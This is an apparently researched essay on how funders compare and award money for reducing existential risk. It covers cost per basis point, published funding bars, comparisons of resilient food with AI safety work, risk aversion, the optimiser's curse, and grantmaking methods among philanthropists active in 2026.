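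Falling birth rates could have a similar effect. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. At 80 years each, 30 billion lives come to about ten times the total for people alive in 2018. The projection assumes fertility stays low for centuries, and groups that have more children could eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and children do not reliably copy their parents' family size.

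### What voters would accept

A government that gave future lives full weight would have reason to spend enormous sums on even small reductions in extinction risk. If 10^16 life-years are at stake, lowering the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 10^12 life-years in expectation. Even if the government valued each life-year at only $100, it should be willing to pay $100 trillion for that reduction, which is close to the world's annual output.

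RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a similar calculation for asteroids. Valuing every present and future life at $50,000 puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion, which would supposedly justify spending $750 trillion a year on preventing an impact, over nine times the world economy. That spending figure implies a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 200,000. Newberry's figures imply a risk of about 1 in 15 billion, which would reduce the justified spending to $10 billion a year. But for a hazard with a yearly risk of 0.01%, the same method would justify spending $15 quadrillion a year.

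Shulman and Thornley write that a government that accepted such reasoning might pay researchers large salaries to abandon any technology that carried a slight existential risk, or build underground colonies and cut their residents off from everyone else. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. They argue that no democratic government could maintain such a policy, and that advocates have a moral reason to respect their fellow citizens' preferences in any case.

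This is why they want governments to keep to ordinary cost-benefit tests and criticise Matheny for comparing a cost estimate that counts future lives with thresholds from standard cost-benefit analysis. A government that approved every project on that basis would soon spend more than most of its citizens would tolerate.

In their view, longtermists would lose little by this restraint, because the best measures against AI disasters and pandemics pass an ordinary test anyway, and further measures can reduce only the risk that remains. Nuclear war is a partial exception. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, so a longtermist government would probably move some money from nuclear work to work on AI and pathogens.

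Shulman and Thornley's claim about diminishing returns is plausible, but a committed longtermist could still regard the remaining risk as an enormous loss. The argument from feasibility is stronger, because a moderate policy that a government adopts protects future generations better than an ambitious one it rejects.

Refuges would rarely pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because they would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them up to the amount citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

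They hope that longtermists can persuade people to pay more. In one survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked respondents to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to imagine a much better future. But opinions that change so much with the wording are a weak basis for a budget. A vote on a small earmarked tax would show more clearly how much people are willing to pay.

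Shulman and Thornley also ask longtermists to commit to these limits, as far as possible, in all their political work, including what they say in private. Otherwise voters would have reason to fear that advocates of a modest programme would demand much larger sacrifices once they had influence. The commitment covers only public money, so a private donor who values future lives more than most voters do could still pay for a refuge.

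## Comparing programmes and setting a funding bar

A programme whose benefits exceed its costs can still be a poor choice, because the same money might buy more protection elsewhere. Many funders narrow their options by comparing whole problems, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, before they look at particular projects.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common screen asks how much harm a problem does, how easily people can make progress on it, and how little others already spend on it. With careful definitions, the three factors multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

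| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollars |

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in spending cancel. Suppose a hazard accounts for 50 million expected deaths and the world spends $200 million on it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 500,000 expected lives. If 1% more spending would solve 0.02% of the problem, then $2 million would save 10,000 expected lives, at $200 each. Scoring each factor out of ten and adding the scores doesn't measure good done per dollar unless every extra point multiplies a factor's value by the same amount.

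Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour only if the first dollars do the most good. They don't when a project works only once it is complete. Donors gave little to the B612 Foundation's private space telescope, for example, but another million dollars would not have helped it find any asteroids, because the telescope would still have been unfinished.

The screen also assesses problems rather than the projects a funder pays for. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) points out that one risk can have many possible countermeasures, so the three factors do not apply straightforwardly to any of them. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation that compares charitable causes, adds that projects within a cause differ enormously in cost-effectiveness and in their chance of doing harm. A good project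 can therefore be passed over because the other projects in its cause are worse on average. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of the effort that effective altruists (people who try to find the most useful ways to give) put into setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing projects across causes.

### Cost per basis point

Projects against existential risk are usually compared by the cost of lowering the risk by one basis point. The toy programme costs $100 million and lowers the risk by one basis point if it works. If it has only a 10% chance of working, it lowers the risk by a tenth of a basis point on average, so it costs $1 billion per expected basis point, and the cost per expected life saved rises from $200 to $2,000.

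Its basis point also measures the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. If only one in ten such catastrophes would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the programme costs $10 billion per basis point of *existential* risk.

A funding bar emerges when a funder ranks the available projects and pays for them in order until the money runs out. Suppose a funder has $500 million and four offers:

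| Project | Cost | Expected reduction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | 2.5 basis points | $20 million |
| B | $150 million | 1.5 basis points | $100 million |
| C | $300 million | 1 basis point | $300 million |
| D | $200 million | 0.2 basis points | $1 billion |

The money runs out after C, so the bar is $300 million per basis point. With $700 million, the funder could also afford D, and the bar would be $1 billion per basis point. If the funder expects better offers next year, it should set a stricter bar now and save some money. The bar depends on the budget and the alternatives, and only indirectly on how bad extinction would be.

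### Ten ways to find a threshold

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) reviews ten ways to judge whether a project is good enough to fund. SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned the review some years earlier.

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No |
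| Direct estimates of risk reduction | With effort | Maybe |
| Comparing projects' relative value | Yes | Maybe |
| Estimating intermediate outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Yes | No |

A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the programme and some without. Shapley values, which divide credit for a joint result among its contributors, would need a copy for every combination of contributors. A few programmes could more realistically use a natural experiment. For example, a fellowship could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. Most programmes have too few cases for this.

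An evaluator can estimate the reduction in risk directly by multiplying the chances of success at each step by the size of the effect. Sempere warns that the result may not persuade anyone else, or even the evaluator. Asking several people how much more they value one project than another captures their intuitions, but it is slow and hard to check. Research papers, policy meetings and trained staff are easier to count, but someone must still decide how many papers are worth one meeting. Rubrics have a similar problem, because a project that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as valuable.

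Copying other funders can go wrong if each funder waits for the others to act. The Long-Term Future Fund, an obvious model for small grants, spends only about an hour on each. Sempere accepts that funders must rely on expert judgement for now.

The recommendations are sensible, but funders still need direct estimates. Counting papers cannot show whether a project meets a bar expressed in basis points, and Sempere's own three bars depend on guesses about the total risk or how much of it people can remove.

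The most demanding bar comes from assuming that funders concerned with existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the total risk is 7% to 30% over roughly a century. If they spent all of it and eliminated the risk, they would pay an average of about $5.4 million per basis point. Sempere would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper than that. If the total risk were only 1%, the same calculation would give $30 million to $150 million per basis point. Under this method, people who think the world is safer should accept more expensive projects, because the same money is divided over less risk.

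At the other extreme, Sempere sets a ceiling of about $3 billion, imagining 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, to eliminate the risk of an otherwise certain catastrophe. Anything more expensive could not solve the problem even if humanity devoted itself to the task. Sempere concedes that the ceiling does not strictly bind a small donor, but treats a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency.

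A benchmark based on technical AI safety research, which can absorb more money fairly easily, falls between them. Sempere supposes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in the field for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and have together lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. This gives a cost per basis point of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million. SoGive's editors suspected that the field was smaller and had achieved more. The figures also leave out the possibility that safety researchers have increased the risk by drawing attention to how powerful AI could be.

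The cost estimate from Sempere's model depends heavily on how the simulated results are averaged. The mean cost is $94 billion per basis point, because in a few simulated cases the researchers achieve almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. Averaging the basis points bought per dollar, then inverting the result, gives about $7.4 million per basis point. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should use the second method.

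If the toy programme with a 10% chance of working would reduce existential risk by a basis point, its cost is below the ceiling but far above the AI benchmark. On these figures, a funder should not dismiss it but should probably fund AI safety research first.

### Why published bars disagree

Other published bars cover an even wider range:

| Basis for the bar | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| All the money divided by all the risk | $5.4 million |
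| AI safety research, median | $27 million |
| Median of six answers from funders and researchers | $460 million |
| Largest effort humanity could organise | $3 billion |
| Price of saving a life through global health charities | $3.5 billion |
| A figure from Open Philanthropy | $20 billion |

The highest figure is about 3,700 times the lowest, mainly because the figures serve different purposes. The $3.5 billion figure comes from multiplying 7 billion people by 0.01% and by $5,000, roughly what the best global health charities spend to save a life. It shows when a donor should prefer existential-risk work to malaria nets. The lower figures are meant for a donor who has already chosen existential risk and wants the best project. Similarly, Sempere once valued a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more, but didn't need to pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500.

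The median of $460 million comes from *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (Vasco Grilo, 2022). Most of the six answers were between $100 million and $1 billion, and some were little more than impressions based on the grants available. The outlier was Open Philanthropy's $20 billion, converted from a figure of $200 trillion per world saved that a staff member had mentioned in an interview.

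Grilo thinks that figure is high because Open Philanthropy meant it to be conservative. In a comment on the analysis, David Denkenberger suggested that it applies to the last dollar the funder ever expects to spend, while the others apply to projects funded today. He argued that urgent work should only have to meet the last-dollar bar. If a funder will eventually pay for a food programme anyway, paying now buys more years of protection for the same money. This argument holds if the funder is confident about its future budget, but if the budget shrinks, early spending on expensive projects could crowd out better ones.

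Grilo tested a climate fund against the median bar, assuming a 0.01% existential risk from climate change this century and a very wide range for the cost of preventing emissions. The mean estimate was a risk reduction of 0.64 basis points per $1 billion, or about $1.6 billion per basis point, more than three times the bar. This estimate was probably still too favourable, because a few extremely lucky cases raised the mean to about 100 times the median. Staff at Founders Pledge, which runs the fund, agreed that climate work was not among the best ways to reduce existential risk. But many of the fund's donors would never have given to AI safety, so their donations did not take money away from it.

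### Food after a collapse, compared with AI safety

The most detailed comparisons between programmes come from researchers linked to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of preparation. Denkenberger and colleagues consider disasters that shut down electricity and industry, such as an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyberattack. They propose spending $30 million to $50 million on ten long-range radio stations, 4,000 receivers that can print instructions, tests of guides to farming with hand tools and animals, and help for governments with planning.

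The model multiplies the yearly chance of a disaster by the share of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and the number of years the preparation would last. Dividing the result by the cost gives the gain per dollar. A computer repeats the calculation 32,000 times, taking each input from a range of values, and compares the results with those of a separate model of AI safety spending beyond the first $3 billion.

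The first version uses Denkenberger's inputs and a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and Anders Sandberg supplied the inputs for the second. These are their average inputs for a global shutdown:

| Input | First version | Second version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a global shutdown | 0.3% | 0.09% | 3.3 |
| Long-term potential it would destroy | 16% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Share of that loss preparation prevents | 40% | 3% | 13 |
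| Years the preparation lasts | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | 1.7 |

Denkenberger and colleagues put the full difference in mean cost-effectiveness at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300-fold. The ratios multiply to about 210, and smaller disasters that stop a tenth of the world's industry explain most of the rest. These disasters contribute about as much as global shutdowns in the first version, which doubles the total, but add only a few percent in the second.

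The largest disagreement is over how much good the preparation would do. Sandberg's 3% is one person's judgement. The poll's 40% comes from comparing people's answers with and without preparation. It is crude evidence because people chose from ranges as wide as 10% to 100%, which the researchers recorded as 30%.

Denkenberger and colleagues report how preparation compares with AI safety in two ways, as a ratio of the average benefits per dollar and as the probability that preparation is the better buy:

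| Money spent on preparation | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times as good, over 99% | 20 times as good, 99% |
| The whole programme, on average | 100 times as good, 95% | 0.2 times as good, 76% |
| The last dollar | 20 times as good, 88% | 0.05 times as good, 50% |

In the second version, the whole programme is probably better than AI safety but does only a fifth as much good on average. Both can be true. Suppose preparation always does one unit of good, while AI safety has a 76% chance of doing nothing and a 24% chance of doing 20 units. Preparation does more good 76% of the time, but AI safety does 4.8 units on average. A funder who wants to do the most expected good should compare the averages.

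The high estimated value of the next dollar depends on how quickly returns diminish. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that each extra dollar's effect is inversely proportional to the total already spent, which they put at under $100,000. On that assumption, the next dollar does about 50 times as much good as the average dollar in a $30 million programme. They acknowledge that earlier work on organic farming and do-it-yourself machinery may have been worth tens of millions of dollars to the programme. If that work counted as even $10 million of earlier spending, the next dollar would do only about twice as much good as the average.

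A companion paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, applies a similar method to food that can be produced with little or no sunlight. A version based partly on a survey of researchers gives an 86% probability that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on such foods is more cost-effective than AI safety research, and a version with Sandberg's inputs gives 95%. Both versions give about 99% for the next dollar spent.

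Three evaluators for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, gave the paper overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. The lowest came from Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis. Bates objected to comparing the food programme with AI safety rather than with doing nothing, because a mediocre food programme looks excellent beside a poor AI programme. The survey had eight respondents, two of whom were among the paper's authors, and the "expert" version relied on another author. Bates also doubted that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war, and that the first dollar could be the most valuable if a food is useless until it is fully developed.

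Anca Hanea, a specialist in risk analysis, asked why nobody had tested a different structure for the model. The political scientist Scott Janzwood worried that policymakers would mistake a figure like 84% confidence for an experimental result.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they wanted to attract money to resilient foods without taking it from AI safety. They defended the value of early dollars by noting that cheap initial research can make later work more likely to succeed. They also said that Sandberg had not seen the survey inputs before choosing his own. They accepted that $86 million was probably too low and that future work should examine discounting.

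They also converted their median result to about 500 basis points per $1 billion, or $2 million per basis point, although the per-dollar figure they gave alongside it implies 2,000 basis points per $1 billion. If the programme cost ten times as much as they assumed and achieved a tenth as much, each basis point would cost $200 million. That would still be better than Grilo's median bar but much worse than Sempere's AI benchmark. The criticisms therefore weaken the claim that resilient foods beat AI safety more than the claim that resilient foods deserve some money. The AI estimates in both comparisons are also out of date, since they predate today's systems.

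### Risk aversion and other causes

A funder may also care about the chance that its money achieves nothing or does harm. In a 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy imagined twelve ways a $100 million existential-risk project might turn out and compared them with malaria nets and work on animal welfare. Duffy counted only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years, to avoid relying on a vast future. The table shows four of the twelve, and its last column is adjusted for a mild aversion to wasted or harmful spending.

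| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 | With mild risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect, unreliable | 20% | 55% | 0.15 | 13 | −8 |
| Small effect, reliable | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | 32 |
| Medium effect, reliable | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 | 100 |
| Large effect, unreliable | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 | −500 |
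| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 | 16 |

The medium and large projects are almost equally good on average. But the unreliable one has a 9% chance of making things worse, so even a mildly risk-averse funder would rather do nothing than fund it. Under another version of this risk aversion, the reliable project also scores slightly below zero. A funder who instead worries about the worst outcomes for the world, whoever causes them, would rate the two projects equally and prefer both to nets.

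A donor seems to have little reason to give special weight to its own record. Someone threatened by a pandemic does not care which foundation's money protected them. An aversion to causing harm is easier to defend, and most of the penalty on unreliable projects comes from the chance that they backfire.

Without risk aversion, a project needs to remove about 1.5 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion to be ten times as good as bed nets. Duffy lists several assumptions that favour existential-risk work, including that projects that backfire usually do less harm than successful ones do good. The comparison with animal welfare depends mostly on ethics. Campaigns to free hens from cages score 1,132 healthy years per $1,000 if a hen's welfare counts as much as Rethink Priorities' research suggests, but 73 if a lower estimate of its weight is used.

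Extending the calculation to the distant future makes the results unstable. In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a more general model that uses 150,000 simulations at a time. With a long future included, the average value of an existential-risk project could be positive in one run and negative in the next, because a few simulations in which people settle other stars outweighed the rest. The average stabilised only after billions of simulations. Rethink Priorities' researchers also warned that an overlooked connection between inputs could reverse the result. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where people would settle space quickly, the expected value could be massively negative.

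In May 2026, Rethink Priorities opened a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Its current model scores each option under several moral views and attitudes to risk, then allocates a hypothetical $200 million in $2 million steps, lowering an option's score as it receives more. Nine methods combine the moral views, and the final split is a weighted average of their results. One commenter worried that the team's backgrounds leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities disputed this and said critics could inspect the published assumptions and point out any that looked biased. Publishing the assumptions makes errors easier to find, but it cannot settle moral questions such as how much a hen's suffering matters.

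### The optimiser's curse

The project at the top of a ranked list is usually worse than its estimate suggests. Suppose twenty projects would each reduce existential risk by exactly one basis point, and evaluators are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by half a basis point. The estimates are right on average, but at least one will almost certainly be 1.5 basis points, so a funder who picks the highest will get less than expected. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It gets worse as the list grows longer and the estimates less reliable, so it affects existential-risk projects more than malaria nets, whose effects researchers have measured in trials.

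The remedy is to move each estimate towards what a typical project achieves, and to move unreliable estimates further. Because costs per basis point vary so widely, it is best to work in orders of magnitude:

*adjusted advantage = claimed advantage × s² / (s² + e²)*

Here the advantage is the number of orders of magnitude by which a project beats the typical one, *s* is how much projects truly vary, and *e* is the usual error in an estimate. Suppose the typical project costs $1 billion per basis point, *s* is half an order of magnitude and *e* is a full one. The fraction is 0.25/1.25, or a fifth. A project with an estimated cost of $10 million per basis point appears two orders of magnitude better than the typical one. The adjustment reduces that advantage to 0.4 orders, or a factor of 2.5, so the project's adjusted cost is about $400 million per basis point.

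With the same inputs, the $2 million estimate for resilient foods becomes about $290 million. If the typical project is assumed to cost $100 million instead, the adjusted estimate is about $46 million. The assumed typical cost is a judgement, but a funder who skips the adjustment is in effect assuming that the estimate contains no error. The two versions of the loss-of-industry model differ by 2.5 orders of magnitude, so errors of one order of magnitude or more are quite plausible in this field.

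### Why claimed reductions don't add up

When programmes depend on each other, each can be credited with the whole benefit. Suppose an early-warning network and a vaccine factory together remove one basis point of risk, but neither removes any alone. Without either one, the whole reduction would be lost, so each can fairly be credited with one basis point, even though together they remove only one.

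This can lead to bad decisions as well as inflated reports. Suppose each programme costs $80 million and the bar is $100 million per basis point. Two funders could each approve one programme, counting on the other, and together pay $160 million for a single basis point. They should evaluate the pair as one project.

Shapley values avoid the double counting. The evaluator considers every order in which the programmes could join, notes how much each one adds when it joins, and averages the results. Whichever of the network and the factory joins second adds the whole basis point, so each is credited with half of it. Counterfactual impact has the opposite problem when two programmes could each do the whole job alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but each still gets half the credit under Shapley values.

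Nobody can work out every combination for real programmes, so Sempere suggests a rough substitute, which is to reduce a project's claimed impact in proportion to the number of other people or steps it needs. This is reasonable for sharing credit, but it can mislead a funder deciding what to do next. If the factory already exists and will stay open, an $80 million network buys a whole basis point.

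Even programmes that work independently overlap, as the six policies against nuclear war would. Ten programmes that each cut a risk by 20% would together cut it by about 89%, not by the 200% that adding their separate effects would give.

### When a study is worth buying first

A funder who is unsure about a programme can pay for a study before deciding, but the study is worth buying only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the funder can buy a basis point of risk reduction elsewhere for $500 million, and so values one at that price. The toy programme costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of reducing risk by one basis point. Its expected benefit is therefore $50 million, and the funder should turn it down.

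A perfect study would have a 10% chance of showing that the programme works. If it did, the funder would pay $100 million for a benefit of $500 million, a net gain of $400 million. The study is therefore worth up to 10% of that, or $40 million. If waiting for the results used up two of the ten years of protection, the benefit would fall to $400 million and the study would be worth $30 million.

Most studies make mistakes. Suppose this one approves 80% of programmes that work and 10% of those that do not:

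| | Chance |
|---|---|
| Programme works and passes | 8% |
| Programme fails but passes | 9% |
| Study rejects the programme | 83% |

The funder would pay $100 million in 17% of cases and gain $500 million in 8%, so the study is worth up to $23 million. If the funder could buy a basis point elsewhere for $50 million, even a perfect study would be worthless, because the programme would be too expensive whether or not it worked.

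Research that improves funders' choices is worth more when it can influence more money. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model includes a calculator for this, which counts the cost of research as money that could have gone to existing projects. Suppose a $1 million study has a 10% chance of finding a way to spend money twice as effectively, and funders would adopt it half the time. If the study could move $100 million from projects costing $1 billion per basis point to projects costing $500 million per basis point, its expected gain would be 0.005 basis points. Spending the $1 million directly on existing projects would gain 0.001. The study would be five times as good as direct spending, but only half as good if it could move just $10 million.

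The loss-of-industry programme is a good candidate for this approach. Both versions of Denkenberger and colleagues' model support spending the next dollar on it, but they differ on the last dollar, mainly because the expected reduction in harm from preparation is 40% in one version and 3% in the other. A few million dollars could pay for trials in which people with no farming experience try to grow food from the printed instructions, and for a test of whether the radio messages get through. The results could show whether the remaining tens of millions were worth spending, though not how often industry collapses or whether civilisation would recover.

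## Awarding the money

A good project can go unfunded because nobody with money hears of it, or because two funders each wait for the other to pay. Funders have tried several ways to avoid these problems, and the choice among them matters more as the sums grow.

### Who pays in 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest private funder in the field. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. That covers every cause it supports, including malaria and animal welfare, so only part of the money went to protective programmes. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that by late 2025 it had directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, perhaps a fifth of the total.

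Its largest recent commitment is to global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes commitments of $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, has made "AI resilience" one of its three priorities. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $50 million in awards, most of it to 208 community organisations. These awards have little to do with catastrophes. The foundation also plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year, but that sum covers medical research, work on jobs and other programmes as well as AI resilience.

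The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer. It recommended $34.3 million in its 2025 round (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*), up from $19 million in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). Only about $6.7 million had reached grantees when SFF announced the 2025 results. Another $18.5 million was to come, and $9.7 million depended on the recipients finding other donors to match it.

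Founders Pledge looks for gaps that larger funders leave. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists together spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on unofficial talks between Americans and people close to the governments of rival powers. Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders of these talks.

Public agencies can spend far more on a single countermeasure. The $300 million that Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope for fiscal 2026 is nearly nine times SFF's whole 2025 round. Agencies usually award money through contracts or competitions, and the rules for these let outsiders challenge decisions but also make decisions slower. A change of government can end the work, as happened with the American antiviral programme.

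### A forecast of $40 billion a year

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's forecast that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Berger puts at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The forecast came from a model and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a similar estimate of at least $37 billion by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe.

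Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $97.17 that day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which the company matches at up to three to one. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the pledges are not legally binding.

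The fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion at $87.64 a share. Each $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving's reported minimum for all of 2025. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November 2027.

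Adding the founders' pledges brings the total to about $260 billion. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $13 billion here. Giving $40 billion a year from Anthropic's wealth alone would mean spending 15% of it, so Berger's forecast depends on either unusually fast giving or a large contribution from OpenAI's shareholders.

| Money | Amount | Status |
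|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving in 2025, all causes | over $1 billion | directed to recipients |
| NEO Surveyor, fiscal 2026 | $300 million | approved by Congress |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million | awarded |
| SFF, 2025 round | $34.3 million | recommended, partly conditional |
| Coefficient Giving, global health, 2026–28 | $4.5 billion | promised |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | at least $1 billion in a year | planned |
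| Anthropic's fund, staff pledges and match | about $144 billion | set aside or pledged in shares |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | non-binding pledge |
| New American giving from AI wealth | about $40 billion a year | forecast |

Nobody knows how much of this will go to protective programmes. Anthropic's own recent commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes classes that as policy spending. But even 1% of the forecast would be $400 million a year, more than eleven times SFF's 2025 round.

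### Staff grants, open calls and pooled funds

At most large foundations, staff look for promising work, question the people who would do it, and write a case for their managers to approve. They can also start projects that nobody has proposed. For example, Founders Pledge conceived a forum on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences and gave it initial funding, and other funders later joined. Staff can act quickly and keep a sensitive project confidential.

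This method depends heavily on whom the staff know and what they already believe. They may never consider a researcher outside their circle. Grantees may also hesitate to criticise the staff who will decide on next year's budget.

An open call reaches people the funder doesn't know, but most applicants spend time applying and receive no funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines 300 people each spending a day applying for a one-year fellowship. Their applications would take more research time than the fellowship pays for.

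Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) describes a call that drew nearly 500 applications for 12 grants totalling $5.44 million. If each application took five working days, applicants spent about 11 person-years on them. At $100,000 a year, that work cost about $1.1 million, equal to a fifth of the money awarded. If each application had taken an hour, the cost would have been about $30,000.

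Some funders have shortened their forms accordingly. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, asks for an initial application that takes under an hour and promises a final decision within eight weeks. Short forms leave more for evaluators to find out, which takes the funder more time.

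A rejection is also weak evidence that a project is bad. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications. The programme turned down many good ideas because it could not examine them closely enough, had a conflict of interest or lacked the money. A second funder who holds a rejection against an applicant may therefore be penalising them for reasons unrelated to the project's quality.

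Pooled funds combine money from many donors and let a small team choose the grants, which suits donors who give too little to hire staff. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out about $12.2 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or $37,000 each on average. Half its applicants received an answer within 29 days. Few large foundations would find it worthwhile to assess so many small requests.

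The drawback of a pooled fund is that all its donors depend on the same few judges. Outsiders may also struggle to check the results. Fifty-two of the fund's grantees, who received $1.41 million between them, asked it not to publish reports on their grants.

### Regranting

A funder can instead give several people their own budgets and let each make grants. These regrantors may know a field better than any foundation's staff, and a project needs to persuade only one of them. The website Manifund publishes the regrantors' names, the amounts they give and their reasons, sometimes with a note about conflicts of interest. The AI safety group Apart Research raised $135,000 there, including $100,000 from the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

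Letting a single regrantor approve a grant is a weakness when the project could do harm. Suppose ten regrantors consider the same dangerous virus experiment, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. If they judge independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fund it. A funder can reduce this danger by requiring a second opinion on risky biology, while leaving regrantors free to fund ordinary research without one. Regrantors also tend to fund people they know. This is partly why regranting works, but it also means that regrantors need to disclose these relationships.

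### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

With a prize, the funder names a goal and pays whoever reaches it. The Ansari X Prize paid $10 million in 2004 for a privately built crewed spacecraft that reached space twice within two weeks. The competing teams together spent around $100 million. The sponsors did not have to guess which design would work. They had insured the prize, so the insurer covered the $10 million, and the sponsors owed premiums whether or not anyone won.

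Competitors bear the cost of designs that fail, so prizes favour people who already have money. Prizes also need a goal that a judge can verify. A sponsor could offer a prize for a cheap sensor that detects airborne viruses, but could hardly offer one for preventing a nuclear war.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. Suppose a government promises to buy 50 million courses of a new antiviral drug at $40 each, and that each course costs $10 to make. A successful firm would earn $1.5 billion before development costs. If development costs $600 million, a firm with a 40% chance of success would break even on average.

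A promise to buy a product gives firms a reason to prepare for a pandemic that may never create a market. But the buyer has to specify the product years ahead, and small firms may run out of money before they deliver. In 2004 the American government agreed to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from a small company, VaxGen, for $877.5 million. It cancelled the contract two years later after VaxGen missed a deadline to start a clinical trial. Paying some of the costs during development would have made failure less likely, but the government would have lost more if the vaccine had failed anyway.

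### The S-process

SFF's method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), combines the judgement of several evaluators without asking them to agree. In 2025 it had twelve, whom it calls recommenders, and Tallinn was the only funder. The round went roughly as follows:

1. Organisations applied, and some received a speculation grant, an early payment that also guaranteed them a place in the main evaluation.
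2. Each recommender estimated how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more.
3. Software used these estimates to simulate how each recommender would spend a given budget.
4. The recommenders discussed their differences and revised their estimates. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains, they voted on which topics to discuss first.
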